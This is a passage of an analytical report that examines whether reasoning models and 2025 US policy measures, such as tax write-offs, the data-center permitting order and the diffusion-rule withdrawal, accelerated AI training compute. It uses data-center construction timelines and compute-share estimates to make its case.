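Reasoning models can't have caused the surge in chip sales in 2023, because it began more than a year before o1 came out. They also can't have prompted the building of Colossus 1, which opened in the same month as o1. The drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 does have the right timing. That alone wouldn't show that reasoning models caused it, but there is also a specific mechanism to explain the drop, which makes it the best-supported effect of reasoning models on training compute.

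Any upward effect of reasoning models is harder to test. Reasoning models, the switch to Blackwell chips and the change in US policy all came within about a year, and any of them could have raised investment in 2025 and 2026. The upward and downward effects of reasoning models can also cancel out. If a lab gets three times as many chips as it otherwise would have, but uses a third as large a share of them for its final run, its training compute stays on trend. A steady trend therefore doesn't rule out large effects in both directions.

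Data on how labs divide their compute would separate these effects. The compute of a lab's final run is

total compute × R&D share × final run's share of R&D

and the growth factors of the three terms multiply. For example, Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply total compute growing 4x a year while the R&D share fell from 74% in 2024 to about 50% in 2025. If final runs had kept their 2024 share of R&D, roughly 10%, their compute would have grown only 2.7x. To reach 4.5x, that share would have had to rise to about 17%.

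If several labs published these shares for each quarter since 2023, outsiders could see whether the final run's share fell after September 2024 and later recovered, as Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 predicts. They could also see whether customers' use of agents led labs to add at least as many chips as it diverted from research.

The shares would need careful definitions. A model generating attempts for reinforcement learning does the same work as a model answering customers, and labs can train later models on the results of either, so two labs with identical operations could report very different amounts of training compute. The shares also wouldn't show why the total grew, since a lab adds chips in the same way whether revenue, investment or a faster building permit made it possible. Comparing the dates of contracts and construction starts with those of revenue growth and policy changes would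 give better evidence of the cause.

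## Evidence on government policy as a cause

In 2025 the federal government took five steps that could have sped up the growth of training compute by the end of 2026. The table gives the earliest date at which each could have affected a released model, assuming about six weeks to install new chips (close to the shortest delay in Epoch AI's estimates), then 100 days for pretraining and a month or two for later training.

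| Measure | Date | Route to a training run | Earliest effect on a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 AI order | 20 January 2025 | Less reporting to the government | Mid-2025 |
| Withdrawal of the chip diffusion rule | 13 May 2025 | More chips for sites abroad | Late 2025 |
| Full first-year tax write-offs | 4 July 2025 | Lower after-tax cost of chips | Early 2026 |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Only through other measures | None of its own |
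| Data-center permitting order | 23 July 2025 | Faster construction of new sites | September 2026 at the fastest known pace, early 2028 for an average gigawatt site |

### What each measure changed

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. It didn't limit the size of a run or require permission for one. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained with well over 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company must have done most of the training while the order was in force.

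The diffusion rule would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. The Biden administration issued it on 15 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* that the regulations stayed unchanged until the department published a formal notice.

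Since the rule's main requirements never applied, withdrawing it could prevent a slowdown but could hardly push growth above the existing trend. Any benefit would also have gone mainly to sites abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, expected the withdrawal to open up AI projects with countries that the rule would have restricted. Those countries included Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates had no capacity in November 2025 and was due to open with about 250,000 H100e in December 2026, too late for any model released in 2026.

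The tax measure lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. It is part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, and it covers equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. A company that buys $1 billion of chips and pays 21% tax saves $210 million in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year, and those savings together would be worth about $175 million at a 10% discount rate. The full write-off is therefore worth $35 million more, or 3.5% of the price. The previous law already let companies deduct 40% of the cost immediately in 2025 and 20% in 2026, so the gain over that law is about $21 million in 2025 and $28 million in 2026.

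The AI Action Plan is a policy statement with no legal force of its own. The permitting order was issued the same day as the plan, and the trade publication Data Center Frontier, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), described it as directly carrying out the plan's infrastructure section.

The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, appears in the Federal Register (2025). It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. A project qualifies if, for example, its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. The order gave several agencies new tasks:

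- The Commerce Department was to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.
- Agencies had ten days to identify existing exemptions from detailed environmental review that could help these projects.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 180 days, until 19 January 2026, to write guidance on reusing polluted land.
- The Army had the same 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for work affecting water.
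- The Interior, Energy and Defense Departments were to make federal land available.

Most of these steps start a further process, and none approves a particular site. The order also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't by itself trigger a federal environmental review. That could save time for a project that takes the aid, but it doesn't help a privately funded project.

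The same order revoked Biden's order of 14 January 2025, which also aimed to put large AI data centers on federal land. So part of the 2025 policy shift replaced one plan for faster construction with another. Its effect is the difference between the two plans, which is smaller than the effect of introducing a plan where none existed.

### Construction times

The 2025 measures came too late to have caused most of the large sites operating in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build. At that pace, a site that reached a gigawatt in November 2026 would have begun construction around October 2024, before the presidential election. A site begun on the day of the permitting order would not reach a gigawatt until late August 2027.

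Construction times vary widely around the average. When Epoch AI launched its site database, it found in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, counting expected completion dates for unfinished sites. Epoch AI measures from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so the figures leave out the months a developer spends finding land, arranging power and getting permits. Those are the steps that a permitting order could shorten.

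A site can also start operating long before it reaches a gigawatt. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had its first 147 MW running after 13 months, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. The study estimates that a typical large US project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, even in states with favorable rules such as Texas. At Abilene's pace, a site started in late July 2025 would have opened in late August 2026 and could have contributed to a model in early 2027.

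Stargate's seven US sites allow a rough test, because only one of them predates the policy shift. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

| Site | Construction began | Capacity in April 2026 | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Q2 2024 | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 0 | 2.0 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 0 | 1.2 GW |
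| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Q4 2025 | 0 | 2.2 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Q4 2025 | 0 | 1.4 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Q4 2025 | 0 | under 0.3 GW |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Q1 2026 | 0 | 1.3 GW |

The builders expected to hand over the first buildings in Milam County by October 2026 and in Shackelford County late that year, and the tenants would still have to finish installing the computers. So even if policy was the only reason for these six sites, they could have added almost nothing to training runs in 2026.

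GPT-6 Astra, which had the best-documented large training run of 2026, was trained in Abilene, the only site older than the policy shift. Builders started work there in spring 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the first Nvidia chips arrived in June 2025, a month before the tax law and the permitting order. The tax law can't be the reason the site was built, though it may have lowered the cost of chips that came later.

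### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is the clearest exception to the two-year rule. Epoch AI lists it with no operating capacity on 28 February or 8 September 2025, and about 280,000 H100e on 19 October. Construction began around the first date, so the site took roughly eight months to reach that capacity. A developer that matched this pace could have started a site after the 2025 measures and used it for a model released in 2026.

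The full site took longer. The company had projected that it would reach a gigawatt in 12 months, by February 2026. In early April the site had about 560,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly half a gigawatt. It passed a gigawatt, including cooling, around June, about 16 months after the start.

Colossus 2 began after the change of administration, so it could reflect greater confidence in federal policy. But it began about four months before the tax law and almost five months before the permitting order. The first cluster was running less than three months after that order, when the EPA still had three months to write its guidance. The write-offs probably didn't help much, because xAI was making large losses and had little tax to save.

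The company reached this speed by starting with an existing warehouse and using gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. State and local agencies issue most air permits for such turbines, although they apply federal clean-air law. There seems to be no public record that Colossus 2 used federal land, federal loans or the order's faster reviews. It is unclear whether the site needed any other federal approval. A stricter EPA might have challenged the turbines and delayed the site, so federal inaction could have mattered even if no federal agency acted to speed it up.

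Local decisions matter more for most sites. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2025) said that development is often "hyper local" and that developers negotiate with local agencies for permits, utilities for power and landowners for plots. A few states had begun to offer tax breaks and faster zoning.

### Comparisons that could isolate policy

No published study seems to have estimated how much the 2025 measures changed AI construction or training compute. The Carnegie study comes closest, but it models how taxes, tariffs and delays affect the value of a hypothetical 100 MW data center. It doesn't measure how many more data centers companies built because of the measures.

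The simplest comparison is between growth before and after 2025. Capital spending is the best early sign of a response, because companies can raise it long before a new site opens. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies were raising it by a relatively steady 70% a year and in May 2026 expected similar growth for the rest of the year. The chip and data center figures also show no clear break in 2025. But this comparison can't separate the effect of policy from the effects of other changes, such as the spread of coding agents.

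Comparing the United States with other countries would control for causes that affect every country, such as better models. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), an article on the same Epoch AI data by the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒.

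The 72% includes the first half of 2026, so the US share before then must have been lower. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5x a year implies about 13 million more in the next six months. For the US to have 72% of all 33 million, it must have had about 68% of the first 20 million. The rise was therefore about ten percentage points.

A standard way to estimate a policy effect from such data is to compare the change in the United States with the change elsewhere:

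effect = (US after / US before) ÷ (others after / others before)

The US share of purchases rose from 68% to 78%, so the ratio of US to foreign purchases rose from 2.1 to 3.5, and the formula gives an effect of about 1.7x. This estimate is valid only if the policy did not affect other countries' purchases. If the world's supply of chips is fixed, each extra chip that goes to the United States is one fewer for other countries, and the formula counts it twice, as a US gain and as a foreign loss. The United States would then have received only about 15% more chips than at its old share, and the world total would not have changed.

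Export controls could also have raised the US share of computing power, because reducing China's computing power raises the US percentage even if the US builds no extra data centers. These controls predate the 2025 shift and serve a different purpose. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US controls then largely closed that market, and the share of the world's supply of this memory used by the four big US chip designers jumped in the following quarter.

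It is also unclear when the US share began to rise. In May 2025, before the July measures, the United States already had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large clusters, and China had 15%. That database covers only the clusters researchers could find, while the newer figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic production, so comparing the two can't establish a trend. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data to compare countries and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. Smuggling is another source of error, since Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through 2025, or 1.5–8% of all computing power sold by then.

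Quarterly shares from the customs data would be a better test. A rise in the US share that began in early 2025 would fit export controls or a response to the election, while a rise that began only in late 2025 would fit the tax law better. The diffusion rule would have favored sites in the United States, so its withdrawal should have lowered the US share. The rise in that share is therefore not evidence that the withdrawal worked.

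The most direct test of the permitting order would compare sites that used it with similar sites that didn't. The order allows officials to list qualifying projects and their review schedules on a public website, so researchers could match each one with a project of similar size that started in the same state at about the same time. They would have to account for developers seeking federal help when they face a long federal review. Otherwise, the sites that used the order could look slower than the others even if it saved them time.

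Such a study would also need more accurate dates. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and permits and satellite images can appear well after the work they record. An error of a few months matters because the policy changes took place within six months, even though it is small compared with two years of construction.

Researchers could test the tax law's effect by comparing profitable companies with companies that were losing money and had no immediate tax to save. If the write-offs had a large effect, spending should have risen more at Microsoft and Google than at xAI from the second half of 2025. The comparison would have to account for profitable companies having more cash to spend.

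### Arguments for an effect

Investor confidence could have had an effect sooner than any of the formal measures. Investors decide on a site years before it earns back its cost, so the rules they expect matter to them. Trump presented the $500 billion Stargate project at the White House the day after taking office. Investors who expected lighter rules could have committed money from the November 2024 election onwards, early enough for some of it to reach data centers in 2026. The start of Colossus 2 in early 2025 would also fit this timing.

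The same argument applies to rules that never came into force. Without the policy shift, the diffusion rule would have applied from May 2025, and the reporting requirements of the 2023 order might have become stricter. Growth could then have fallen below its old trend, so the policy shift may have raised growth even if the trend only continued.

The tax law may also have mattered more than its value on paper, because it gives companies cash when they need it. By mid-2026, the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Under the old law, a company that bought $1 billion of chips in 2026 would have saved about $76 million in tax in the first year, if it deducted part of the cost immediately and the rest evenly over five years. With a full write-off, it saves $210 million.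 The extra $134 million would pay for 13% more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit only if the owners of the chips they rent passed on the gain through lower prices or more capacity.

Faster permits could be worth more than the tax break. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate how much different changes would reduce the lifetime value of a 100 MW data center, which is about $10 billion.

| Change | Loss of value |
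|---|---|
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| First-year write-offs end | $61 million |

Saving three months would be worth roughly three times as much as the write-offs. These figures depend on many assumptions about prices and revenue, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the ranking more reliable than the amounts. AI companies also asked for this kind of help. In a policy paper, Anthropic urged the federal government to speed up permits for transmission lines in areas with many data centers and to support domestic production of turbines and grid equipment.

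Even a successful policy of this kind would mostly cause a one-time increase in capacity rather than permanently faster growth. If every large site opened three months sooner, the largest site would have about 1.35 times as much capacity at any given date, assuming growth of 3.3x a year. Once every site was opening three months sooner, growth would return to 3.3x a year. A permanent tax break would also cause a one-time increase, because it makes each year's purchases cheaper by a similar percentage. To raise the growth rate permanently, policy would have to keep removing obstacles every year or attract investment that itself grew faster.

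Much of the effect may also come after 2026. The six newer Stargate sites have more than 8 GW of planned capacity, most of it due by late 2028. By November 2026, delays in finishing data centers were apparently leaving some chips unsold. If buildings and power are replacing chips as the main limit, faster permits will matter more than they did in 2025.

However, some of the largest upcoming sites were already under way before the July measures. Epoch AI's timeline for Meta's Hyperion site begins in December 2024, and its timeline for an almost equally large site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, begins in January 2025. A new record at either site would therefore be weak evidence that the permitting order had an effect.

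### Arguments against an effect

The limited supply of chips is the main reason to doubt that policy raised the total amount of AI computing. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, concluded that chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI computing (CNAS (2026)). Chipmakers need years to add factories. A tax break makes buyers willing to pay more, but while production is fixed, the tax break mostly raises prices or changes who gets the chips. A faster permit likewise lets one buyer install chips that would otherwise have gone to another.

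This limit applies less to a single training run. Even Astra's run used only a tiny share of the world's chips, so policy could have helped one lab get more chips without increasing the world total. But policy would have had to favor that lab over its rivals, and the tax law and the permitting order apply to all of them.

Demand also affects investment far more than the write-offs do. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises the value of a data center by about 8.5%, or some $850 million, which is about 14 times the value of the write-offs. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was growing several-fold a year, so companies had a strong reason to build even without a change in tax law.

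Epoch AI found that at least three of the seven Stargate sites use on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Because the companies paid to avoid the main delay themselves, this also reduces the time that a federal order could save.

The dates rule out the permitting order as a cause for nearly all of the capacity used for training in 2026. They are less decisive for the tax law, which could have affected chip purchases from July 2025, and they can't rule out an effect of confidence, because it has no clear starting date. Any such effect was too small to visibly change the growth of chip sales or capital spending.

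### What could have hidden a policy effect

As with reasoning models, other causes could have offset a policy effect, leaving the growth rate steady. For example, if growth in new computing capacity would otherwise have slowed to 2.2x a year after the 2023 surge, and policy raised that figure by 14%, growth would be the measured 2.5x.

Tariffs, which were part of the same administration's policy, could also offset the write-offs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it, would cost a 100 MW data center $172 million, nearly three times the value of the write-offs. A 5% tariff would cost $43 million, about two-thirds of their value. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) that a 25% tariff on data center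 chips would cause companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of the US capacity planned for 2026–2030. The association lobbies for technology companies, and its members would pay such a tariff, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

Power shortages could have had a similar effect. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in *Special Compute Zones* that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold its production beyond 2030. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, and some take five, according to the Carnegie study. A faster federal permit doesn't help a developer who is still waiting for a transformer. Local opposition can also block a site that federal officials support. Lordstown, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centers.

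None of these offsets has a measured effect on total computing capacity, so they can't support a claim that policy gave growth a large but hidden boost. Testing that claim would require records of what delayed each site and for how long, because a permit that arrived six months early would have made no difference at a site where the turbines came a year late.
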